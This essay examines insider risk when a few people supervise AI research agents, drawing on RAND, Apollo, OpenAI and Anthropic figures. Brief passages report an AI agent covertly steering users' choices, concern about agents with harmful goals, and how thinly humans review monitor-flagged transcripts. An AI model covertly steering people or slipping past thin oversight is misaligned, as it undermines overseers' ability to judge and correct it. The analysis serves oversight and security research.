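# Insider risk when a few people supervise AI research agents

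## What counts as a research secret, and who is an insider?

Insider risk is the security risk that comes from giving people trusted access. Every organisation with something worth taking has it. The risk is hard to manage at companies that build advanced AI systems, because part of what makes one company's models better than another's is unpublished know-how, which employees write down, discuss and remember.

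Research agents are also changing how these companies do research. A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks, such as writing code, running experiments and reporting results, with some human direction. A supervisor directs the agents, judges their results and approves their next steps. An infrastructure administrator runs the machines the agents work on and may be able to open the agents' files, even if the administrator does no research. Research records include the agents' many files, such as code, configurations, experiment results, transcripts of their work and summaries for the supervisor, as well as the notes and messages that human researchers have always produced.

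### Research secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, defines an "algorithmic insight" as a technique, method or design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The definition excludes computing power, raw data and general public knowledge. A research secret is an algorithmic insight that its owner has not published. It might be a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, an adjustment to a model after its main training run, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run.

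It also leaves out model weights, the numbers that a model has learned in training. A thief who gets the file of weights can run the model the same day, but the file is very large and has a definite location, which its owner can guard. An earlier RAND report, from 2024, asked companies to keep weights only on servers and never on laptops, even at the second of its five levels of protection. No comparable rule works for research secrets. Some are big (a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code), but others may fit in a few lines of pseudocode, an informal sketch of an algorithm's steps. Participants in the RAND study pointed to the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable a secret is and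 how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot count on its best ideas being large and easy to guard.

A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the use of only one model. To benefit from the method, the thief needs the computers, data and engineers to apply it, or a buyer who has them. As a rough measure of what methods are worth, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 (2<sup>12/8</sup>) each year. The estimate covers all algorithmic progress, though, much of which was public (the transformer appeared in an open paper), so it is a poor measure of the value of what companies keep secret.

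A secret usually exists in several places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented company where a researcher, Dr Chen, asks a colleague how a training recipe depends on the data. The colleague pastes the entire recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. The recipe is now in its original repository, the channel, the laptop and at least two people's memories, and nobody has a list of the copies.

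In early 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (The Star, 2024), a republished New York Times report that cites two people familiar with the incident. Fortune (2024) adds that OpenAI told its staff that April but did not alert the FBI. The intruder was an outsider, and one incident cannot show how common such thefts are, but this one shows that guarding the build systems does not protect a design that employees have discussed elsewhere.

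Failures can be secrets too. When the RAND team sorted the experts' remarks, one item it listed was the importance of knowing what does not work. A competitor who learns that an approach failed can save the months it would have spent trying it. An agent that logs its experiments will presumably log the failures along with the successes, which makes its records more useful to a thief than a polished write-up of the successful method.

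### How far the RAND study can carry the argument

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the protection of research secrets at greater length than any other source. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, a supplement to a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, had already split RAND's levels into separate levels for secrets and weights. Brass-Gershovich's team recruited 20 experts for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten of whom came in person and ten of whom contributed asynchronously. Before the meeting, the participants filled in worksheets, judging whether each method of attack was feasible for attackers of five grades of ability and how well various defences would work. The team then compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that looked too weak or too strong, interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and searched the literature for real incidents.

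The resulting catalogue lists 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get at a secret. The team took 38 from the earlier report on weights and added six. Two of the additions, the knowledge of former employees and elicitation, would make little sense for weights. Elicitation means steering a friendly conversation until the other person reveals more than they meant to. Participants repeatedly said that human sources worried them most, and they judged that even the least capable attackers could exploit what former employees know.

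These are judgements about what could happen. The study does not measure how often anyone steals a research secret, or by which route, and does not estimate how much damage a given theft would do. It also describes its catalogue as incomplete. The panel leaned heavily towards security. The table of participants' expertise has four entries each for security engineering and security leadership, but only one each for AI research and AI safety. The workshop's three central questions were what counts as an insight, who could compromise one, and which defences help. None covered what happens when agents take over much of the research, although the report warns that internal AI tools may surface restricted material to people without permission to see it.

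The team used the ratings to build five insight security levels, or ISLs. Each level is a set of measures and includes everything in the levels below it. The measures range from software updates to staff vetting and separately guarded compartments of information.

- ISL1 should stop amateurs, such as a hobbyist with several days and up to $1,000 to spend.
- ISL2 should stop most opportunistic professionals, such as a capable lone hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
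- ISL3 should stop criminal groups of about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have less money and skill but already hold access.
- ISL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state agencies, on the scale of 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million.
- ISL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, on the scale of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

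The levels describe what a company would probably need to keep a given secret from a given attacker, and the company decides which secrets are worth that effort. ISL3 covers insiders such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher who acts alone. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has planted or recruited can draw on that service's resources, and the report considers planted operatives only at ISL4 and above.

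### Insiders

Security specialists disagree about who counts as an insider. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper mainly about AI systems that might turn on the organisations using them, reserve the term for someone who has been given access to something an organisation values and who exploits that access, or intends to, in a breach of trust that could do damage. Two government bodies define the term far more broadly. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, applies it in its guidance page *Defining Insider Threats* to anyone who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Until May 2023, NPSA, the British authority on personnel security, required that the person exploit their access or intend to. It dropped the requirement partly because its research showed that people with legitimate access also cause harm unintentionally.

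In the narrower sense used here, an insider is a person trusted with access who uses it, or intends to use it, in ways that cause harm. The broad usage reminds managers that every employee carries some risk, but it applies the same word to an honest supervisor and a spy. That makes it a poor fit for a question about a few highly trusted people, most of whom will presumably never harm anyone. Insider risk is a wider concept than the narrow definition of an insider, because the risk comes from the decision to trust someone and exists before anyone has done anything wrong.

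Secrets can leave through a trusted person in several ways, and the way they leave affects what an attacker gets. In deliberate theft, the insider chooses what to take, perhaps for money, a cause, a grievance or a better job elsewhere. Under coercion, someone else makes that choice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a common pattern in which an adversary talks an employee into a small, apparently harmless breach of the rules, then reveals that it was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless the employee keeps cooperating. Martin and Mercer place insiders on a spectrum from those who act on their own to those directed by a hostile state. They add that most known insiders became threats only after they were hired.

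Careless employees do not intend harm. CISA distinguishes the negligent employee, who knows the rules and ignores them, from the one who makes a mistake, such as sending a document to the wrong address. A researcher who says too much over dinner at a conference could be either. A stolen account is different because an outsider has obtained the employee's password or session and acts under the employee's name. The employee may have done nothing. The outsider is not an insider in any useful sense, but the company's decisions about access still determine how much can be lost, because the intruder can open anything the employee could.

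### Knowing a secret and being able to open it

A person can have access to research secrets without knowledge of them, or the reverse, but the definitions from both government bodies mention access and knowledge together, as if they were much the same thing.

Personal knowledge is what someone understands and could explain or rebuild without opening a record. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which a person can use but has not written down and may be unable to state fully, such as an experienced engineer's feel for when a training run is about to go wrong. Reach is the share of a laboratory's research secrets whose records a person could open with their present access, whether or not they understand them. If a laboratory has *N* secrets and a person can open the records of *n* of them, their reach is *n*/*N*.

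Suppose a laboratory has 40 research secrets. One of its researchers invented a method for keeping large training runs stable. She could explain it at a whiteboard or rebuild it at a competitor, and she has a good deal of tacit knowledge about when it fails. Her account opens her own team's files, which cover four secrets, so her reach is 10 per cent. She would still know the method if the laboratory closed her account.

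In the next building, a supervisor's agents found a comparable method over a weekend. He read their summary and approved the follow-up experiments. He knows what the method achieves and roughly how, but it is doubtful that he could rebuild it without the transcripts. His agents work on several projects, and his account can open the records of 12 secrets, a reach of 30 per cent. He would lose much more than the researcher would if their accounts were closed.

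The storage system's administrator can open all 40 but could not explain any of them. She is still a risk, because copying a file does not require understanding it and a buyer can supply the expertise. If someone coerces her, her ignorance matters even less, because that person may know exactly which folder to ask for.

The engineer who left last year took no files, and the laboratory closed his accounts, so his reach is zero. But he remembers three secrets fairly well. He may be vague about exact settings, and the field may overtake what he knows, but the laboratory cannot take that knowledge back by changing permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees often may not recognise the knowledge they carry as proprietary. If he talks, the narrow definition of an insider fits him badly, because he has no access left to misuse. The risk is still insider risk, since it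 comes from access that the laboratory once gave him.

Reach is a crude measure because it counts a minor trick and a breakthrough as one secret each, and it doesn't account for whether anyone would notice 40 folders being copied. It is useful for showing which remedies can work. A laboratory can cut a person's reach in an afternoon, but it can limit personal knowledge only beforehand, by controlling who learns what. A stolen account exposes everything within the employee's reach but nothing that is only in the employee's head, while a careless conversation at a conference mostly exposes what the speaker knows.

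Research agents could reduce the number of people who know each secret while increasing the number of secrets each person can access. If agents do work that once took a dozen researchers, fewer people may learn any one technique well enough to explain it. The remaining supervisors may each need records from more projects, and those records may be fuller, since an agent's transcript can include steps that a human researcher would not have written down. Neither change is inevitable, because a supervisor who checks the agents' work closely may come to know a technique as well as its inventor would have, and a laboratory can give each supervisor access to very little. But where both changes do occur, it is not obvious whether the laboratory becomes easier or harder to protect from its own staff.

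## How many people now supervise how much automated research?

Whether a few people will soon have access to most of a laboratory's secrets depends on the share of research done by agents and the number of people supervising them. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published many figures on the agents' share, measured in running hours, percentages of work and numbers of agents. These figures show that delegation is growing fast, but not how many people supervise the agents.

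### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time.

The measure counts agents' running time, not their output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays into 24.8 hours of running time per eight-hour human day, which several agents can accumulate by running at once. An agent that spends six hours stuck on a broken script adds as much to the total as one that spends them finding a better training method. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If some of them hardly use agents,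 the people who direct agents all day use more agent time than the average suggests.

By November the figure had risen to 5.7, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They describe it in one place as agent-workdays per human workday and in another as agent-workdays per researcher per day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) specifies calendar days. If that is correct, a researcher's agents put in 39.9 workdays in a seven-day week, or about 8 for each day of a five-day human working week. Agent time would then have grown 2.6-fold since August instead of 1.8-fold.

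If the figure is per calendar day, each researcher uses 45.6 agent-hours a day on average, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that in June the heaviest 1 per cent of users across the whole company used more than 60 agent-hours a day. The average researcher's use in the autumn was therefore not far below the threshold for the top 1 per cent a few months earlier.

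Use is very uneven, though. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. OpenAI's September figures counted agents at each day's peak and included subagents, which other agents launch, so someone counted as running 16 agents may have given instructions to only one or two. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, puts the median researcher's use in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000, almost ten times as much. If supervision is becoming concentrated at OpenAI, it is most likely happening among these heavy users, but a large bill could come from one ambitious project as easily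 as from a dozen small ones.

The agents also need a lot of help. Over the six months before the September post, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. According to the November update, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October for tasks of four to eight hours, and from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours. Agents succeeded unaided 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 per cent when launching them, and 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that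 work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

A supervisor who has to step in during most long tasks can oversee only a limited number of them, and probably learns something about each. This limit is an inference from the intervention rates, since OpenAI has not reported how many tasks one person can oversee well. If the inference is right, each person will be able to supervise more tasks as agents improve, and the agents' unaided success rate on the longer tasks has nearly tripled in seven months.

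### Anthropic's automation levels

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, September 2026) measures delegation by the role AI plays in a piece of work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, with six automation levels ranging from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop.

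The levels just below full autonomy matter most for personnel security. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At AL4, "AI leads", a person gives a high-level request and agents complete most of the task from end to end. The person supervises the agents, corrects them and approves the results. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL5, an AI system would identify a problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement.

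By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. (*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters report by Soni, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.) More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5. Subtracting the 26 per cent that Claude led leaves about two-thirds of the work at AL3, where somebody still has to fit the parts together and so has a good chance of learning how the method works. A person who approves a finished result at AL4 may learn less. The index rates only how the work was done, so it does not measure what anyone learned.

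Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any one time in August. The number per supervisor depends on how many people share the agents. If 1,000 people do, each would have 30 on average, and if 3,000 do, each would have ten. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. If the 30,000 include waiting sessions, far fewer agents were working at any given moment.

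The two companies' figures cannot be compared directly. Keeping 30,000 agents running would take almost 16,000 researchers at OpenAI's autumn average of about two running agents per researcher. Unless Anthropic has that many people, either its staff each run many more agents or the companies are counting different things.

Anthropic's figures for code are higher still, but they are weaker evidence about research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Pistillo and colleagues report more than 90 per cent by November. The codebase includes product software as well as research code, and a person can understand code without having typed it. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024,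 but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with AI as without it, and the company expected the real gain to be somewhat lower.

### Execution, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues use "Handoff" for the gradual delegation of all AI research and development inside a company to agents, until no human remains in the loop. They worry that a company could hand control to agents with harmful goals of their own, and they say little about people leaking secrets. But their division of Handoff into the execution of work, the review of that work, and decision-making is useful here, because each gives people a different chance to learn a secret. Someone who builds a method usually comes to know it well, and someone who reviews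 it may learn it by reading. A person who only decides whether to fund the next experiment needs to know that the method works, but perhaps not how.

OpenAI's agents in October still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, so the report's assessment that execution is close to fully automated seems too strong for OpenAI. It may be more accurate for code at Anthropic. Much of the review has also shifted to AI monitors, which check most of what agents do, while people read only a tiny fraction.

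Decision-making has shifted least from people to AI. People at both companies still set research priorities and decide whether to start costly training runs or release models. But the report's summary cites the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent at Anthropic as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The definition of AL4 does not support this reading. At that level a person still supervises the work and approves its outputs, so an agent can lead a quarter of the tasks without having authority over any release.

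Ideas also still come mostly from people. Infobae reports that when OpenAI asked its researchers about the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September, its pre-training researchers credited all of them to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. Researchers may tend to credit themselves, but if these accounts are roughly right, most of OpenAI's important recent secrets have at least one human author who understands them.

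Outsiders cannot easily check any of this, because the companies choose what to measure, when to publish and how to define their terms. Anthropic derives its automation levels from its own work records, including Slack messages. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, assessed AI's effect on Anthropic's research in October. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive outside assessment so far, but say that redactions covered most of the decisive evidence and that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work was dropped midway. Anthropic has said it will place independent evaluators inside the company with access to its internal data. For now, the direction of change is more reliable than any single percentage.

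### More agents per person, or fewer people?

A rising ratio of agents to people is compatible with a growing staff. It is also easy to run together three changes that need not happen at the same time: smaller teams on each project, more projects for each person, and a smaller staff overall. Simple accounting links them. Count one assignment each time a person works on a project. Adding up the assignments by person or by project must give the same total, so

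staff × average projects per person = projects × average people per project.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers working on ten projects, with ten people on each. Agents then improve until one person can run a project. The laboratory could keep everyone and start 90 new projects, with one person on each project. It could keep the original ten projects and only ten researchers. Or it could keep ten researchers and have them run 100 projects, ten each. Team size falls from ten to one in every case, but only in the last does one person supervise several projects, and the first involves no job losses.

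There is suggestive evidence that automated research projects need fewer people. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents studied how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. This shows that a project can proceed with very little human labour, although the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and one project selected for publication cannot show how large teams normally are.

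Researchers also seem to ask one another for less help. OpenAI found that posts had declined in one of its main internal channels for technical support. Attendance at several teams' troubleshooting office hours fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* says colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, and calls each one that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". A colleague who helps fix an experiment often learns what it is for, so fewer requests could mean that fewer people learn any one technique. But many of the questions were presumably about broken tools, and answering those would have taught the helper little that was worth stealing.

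OpenAI's surveys suggest that researchers would accept smaller teams if they had to. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers show how highly researchers value the agents but do not show that OpenAI has removed anybody from a team.

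**More projects per person.** The companies have measured something close to this trend. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026 since the series began in January 2025. The number rose along with the adoption of Codex, but the company's computing power also grew over the same period. Anthropic writes that its staff are "moving faster and covering a broader surface". In one example, an engineer oversaw Claude as it shipped more than 800 fixes in April for a type of error in the company's API, the interface through which customers' software uses its models. The engineer estimated that a human would have needed four years, partly because fixing other people's bugs requires keeping so much unfamiliar context in mind.

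There is good evidence that each person now oversees more work, but that work doesn't necessarily involve more secrets. A researcher can run 50 experiments on one training method without learning about any other, while an engineer who repairs code across the company may encounter dozens of projects. Experiment counts don't distinguish between these cases, so the claim that each person now supervises more projects is still an inference.

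None of these accounts shows whether research staff numbers have fallen overall, because none gives a total headcount from before and after the spread of agents. They also don't give the number of people who work on a typical project or can open the agents' records. The companies presumably have much of this information. The closest thing to hiring evidence suggests growth, but in only one area. OpenAI says the documented human effort it devoted to safety and alignment grew by 77 per cent between January and September, partly because it hired people and partly because existing researchers moved into the field. This does not show whether the whole research organisation grew, and the transfers could have left other teams smaller.

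*When AI builds itself* presents two hypothetical scenarios for how much work a company of 100 people could do with AI. In the first, which Anthropic thinks unlikely, AI progress stalls and today's systems spread through the economy. Anthropic suggests that 100 people could then increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee would sit on top of "a pyramid of agents". In the second, laboratories keep finding efficiency gains that build on one another, and 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic does not predict in either scenario that an AI laboratory will shrink to 100 people. A laboratory with 5,000 people could keep all of them and attempt far more research.

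Which way staffing goes may depend on what runs short. Pistillo and colleagues invoke Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process. If agents take over a share *p* of the work and do it *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *p* at 0.9, the process can run at most ten times as fast, however fast the agents become, because people still do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that competition will push companies to hand that tenth to agents too. But a company could also hire more people to do it, since each hour of human judgement now allows up to ten times as much research. More capable agents could therefore lead a laboratory to employ more supervisors if human attention is the main constraint. If computing power is the main constraint, extra supervisors would have little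 to direct, and the case for a smaller staff is stronger. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort, and says that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease, so either outcome remains possible.

### What a laboratory could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. It argues that automation might lead companies to employ fewer researchers and leave fewer people in control of AI development, but it presents both as possibilities that need data. Several of the metrics would provide some of that data.

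One metric Chan and colleagues propose is researcher headcount, which they consider relatively straightforward for companies to track and feasible for outsiders to estimate from public sources. Yearly figures would show whether the number of research staff is falling. Separate counts for people who direct agents and people who run infrastructure would make the figures more useful, because OpenAI's broad definition of a researcher includes both. Another metric, how researchers divide their time, could show whether people are moving from doing experiments to checking them, and a breakdown by project would show whether each person is covering more projects. Chan and colleagues also recommend that companies keep lists of the permissions they give to AI systems. These lists could show which agents work across several projects. The supervisors of those agents may need wide access too.

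The metrics that Chan and colleagues recommend do not include the number of people who can open agents' records. A laboratory could count them using its access logs and permission settings, and also report the median number of people assigned to each project and of projects assigned to each person. Publishing names would give an adversary a list of targets, and even team-level figures might reveal where the valuable work is. For such cases, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies share some metrics only with auditors or government officials. A laboratory could tell them, for example, how many accounts can open the records of one project, of ten, or of more than half of all projects, without identifying the account holders. Repeating the count every few months would show whether access was becoming concentrated, even if the laboratory was hiring at the same time.

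## What does a supervisor still know about the work?

Counting the accounts that can open a project's records does not show how many people understand the project. One supervisor may have read dozens of transcripts, and another only the summary at the top. The difference matters most when they leave, because they take what they learned with them.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Suppose agents find a way to keep large training runs stable. Someone who knows which direction works knows what kind of change solved the problem, and so can say where a competitor should look. The exact recipe includes the settings, the order of the steps and the code that carries them out. A person may also know what failed, such as the dozen plausible fixes that made things worse. Making the method run on thousands of chips, some of which break down or behave oddly, is a separate skill, and much of it is tacit.

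Supervisors are most likely to know which direction works, because it is hard to approve the next step without some idea of where the last one led. Anthropic described setting the direction as "the only meaningful role a human played" in its project where agents designed every experiment. But supervisors may know only what the agents told them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was covertly favouring. Their paper does not give how often people chose that option without such an agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. The result is still a reason to doubt that everyone who approves a direction has understood the case for it.

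Supervisors lose knowledge of the exact recipe most easily. They rarely need to remember whether a setting was 0.02 or 0.03, because the agents can read it in a configuration file. Researchers who work by hand look up such details too, but they are more likely to remember them because they have typed them in and spent hours tracking down their own typing mistakes.

A supervisor probably still knows about some of the failures. They hear about the big ones, because those explain why the agents propose a change of direction, but hundreds of small ones are recorded only in the logs.

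People keep the skill of making things run only if they keep practicing it. At OpenAI, they still get practice launching training runs, but agents can usually monitor a run unaided. Watching runs go wrong presumably teaches engineers to recognize when another is about to, so the agents are strongest at one of the tasks that build this skill.

All of this is inferred from who does which part of the work. Testing what supervisors can explain without consulting their records might give a different answer.

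### How much do people read?

Pistillo and colleagues report that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week and that people review about 50. They take the first number from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development and the second from its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Mint, which found both numbers in the September post, explains that the flagged transcripts go through another round of automated review and that only the highest-priority cases reach a person. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, adds that AI control researchers, who work on keeping AI systems safe even if those systems misbehave, read those cases.

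The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The human reviewers therefore see about one in every one to two million. Even at the lower total, reading each transcript for one minute would take more than 20,000 full-time readers. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own reporting that the company escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions for review.

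These figures cover dedicated safety review, in which a small team looks for signs that agents are misbehaving. They leave out what supervisors read of their own projects, which could be far more. If 1,000 supervisors at Anthropic each read ten transcripts a week, they would read 200 times as many as the safety reviewers do, but at most 0.02 per cent of the total. Supervisors who read so little may still know what they need to about the work, because a hundred transcripts of failed attempts can sometimes be summed up in one sentence.

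Some projects produce more text than anyone could read. OpenAI set around 10,000 coordinated agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, and they generated 130 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through that much text. Anyone supervising such a project must rely on summaries, most of them presumably written by agents, and it is unclear how faithful those summaries are. Anthropic acknowledges that, even in its safety monitoring, it did not extensively evaluate the steps in which AI condenses transcripts and people review the result.

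People still read code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human code review as the new constraint on Anthropic's work, which suggests that engineers read a lot of code and are under pressure to read it faster. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety document from February 2026, warns that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Pistillo and colleagues present this as something that companies have already reported, but the system card warns only that it could happen and doesn't estimate how often it does. OpenAI similarly warns that people could in future become unable to oversee research they no longer understand.

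### What people learn when AI does the task

The closest experiment comes from software development. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 mostly junior developers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. All were given short coding tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the group without it 67 per cent, with the widest gap on questions about finding and fixing errors. The group with the assistant was about two minutes faster on the tasks on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

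Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Developers who handed over the coding, or relied on the AI to fix their errors, averaged below 40 per cent. Those who asked it for explanations or put conceptual questions to it averaged 65 per cent or more, about the same as people who worked without it. But each subgroup had between two and seven members, who chose their own way of working, so the keener learners may simply have asked better questions.

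A larger experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decided which kind of help each person got. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse in an exam where the chatbot was unavailable. A version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld answers raised practice scores even more, and its users did about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI. If supervisors are like these students, one who asks an agent to explain its method will learn more than one who asks only for the result.

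People can remember little of what they produce with AI. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues, 54 people wrote essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just produced, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. However, a supervisor has more reason to remember a result that could determine how the next model is built than these participants had to remember an essay on a set topic.

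This may not apply well to expert researchers. The developers were learning an unfamiliar tool, whereas a supervisor with ten years' experience can relate each new finding to what she already knows. She may see from one graph why a method works. But she will also get less practice over time, and there is some evidence that experts can lose skills this way. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that points out possible growths. Every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 of these examinations. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Spotting growths is also a different kind of skill from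 designing experiments.

The experiments make it plausible that supervisors who delegate heavily will be worse at rebuilding and debugging a method than people who built it themselves. They are weaker evidence about whether supervisors will remember the central idea, which a competitor might want most.

### What fits in a supervisor's head?

For the compact kind of research secret that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry could leak in a phone call, reading one summary may be enough.

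Expertise also helps people remember what they see. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about four, but the master's advantage disappeared when the pieces were arranged at random. He remembered real positions better because he recognised familiar patterns in them. A senior researcher reading about a new training method probably has a similar advantage over an administrator reading the same file, although chess is very different from machine learning.

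Suppose a supervisor reads this invented training trick once: "After the first fifth of the run, drop every example that a small model already predicts well. Bring them all back for the last 2 per cent." He approves a larger test and joins a competitor six months later, having forgotten both numbers. The competitor can test every combination of five values for each number in 25 small training runs, then check the best few at a larger scale, since settings that work in small runs may fail in big ones. This would cost little for a company that already trains large models. Without the hint, its researchers might never have thought of dropping the easy examples, let alone of bringing them back.

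Suppose his agents also built a data-cleaning pipeline of 40,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful code review, he would need 100 hours to read it, and he still could not recite it. But its most useful lessons fit in a sentence. He may remember that the pipeline has eight stages, that removing duplicates at an earlier stage produced most of the gain, and that a compute-heavy filter did nothing.

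Research agents could make these fragments more valuable to whoever receives them. A company that once needed a team of engineers to turn a rough description into a working pipeline could give the description to agents instead, though their version would lack the hundreds of small repairs in the original. But agents might also find the same trick unaided a few months later, which would shorten the advantage of hearing it early. Nobody knows yet which effect is larger.

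Delegating research to AI agents probably protects long, detailed procedures better than short ideas. A supervisor who never learned the details of a procedure cannot reveal them, whether under pressure or in casual conversation. But the supervisor may know an idea that fits in two sentences as well as the researcher who would have discovered it before agents did the work.

### When a supervisor joins a competitor

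A company that hires an experienced supervisor gains someone who knows which research directions are promising and which ones the old employer spent three months on without success. It also gains the supervisor's skill in running agents, which is not a trade secret. Much of this transfer is legal, and courts have to use trade-secret law to identify the part that isn't.

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 US federal law, a trade secret is information that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An unpublished training method can easily qualify, and so can knowledge of failures. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, gives the example of lengthy and expensive research proving that a process will not work.

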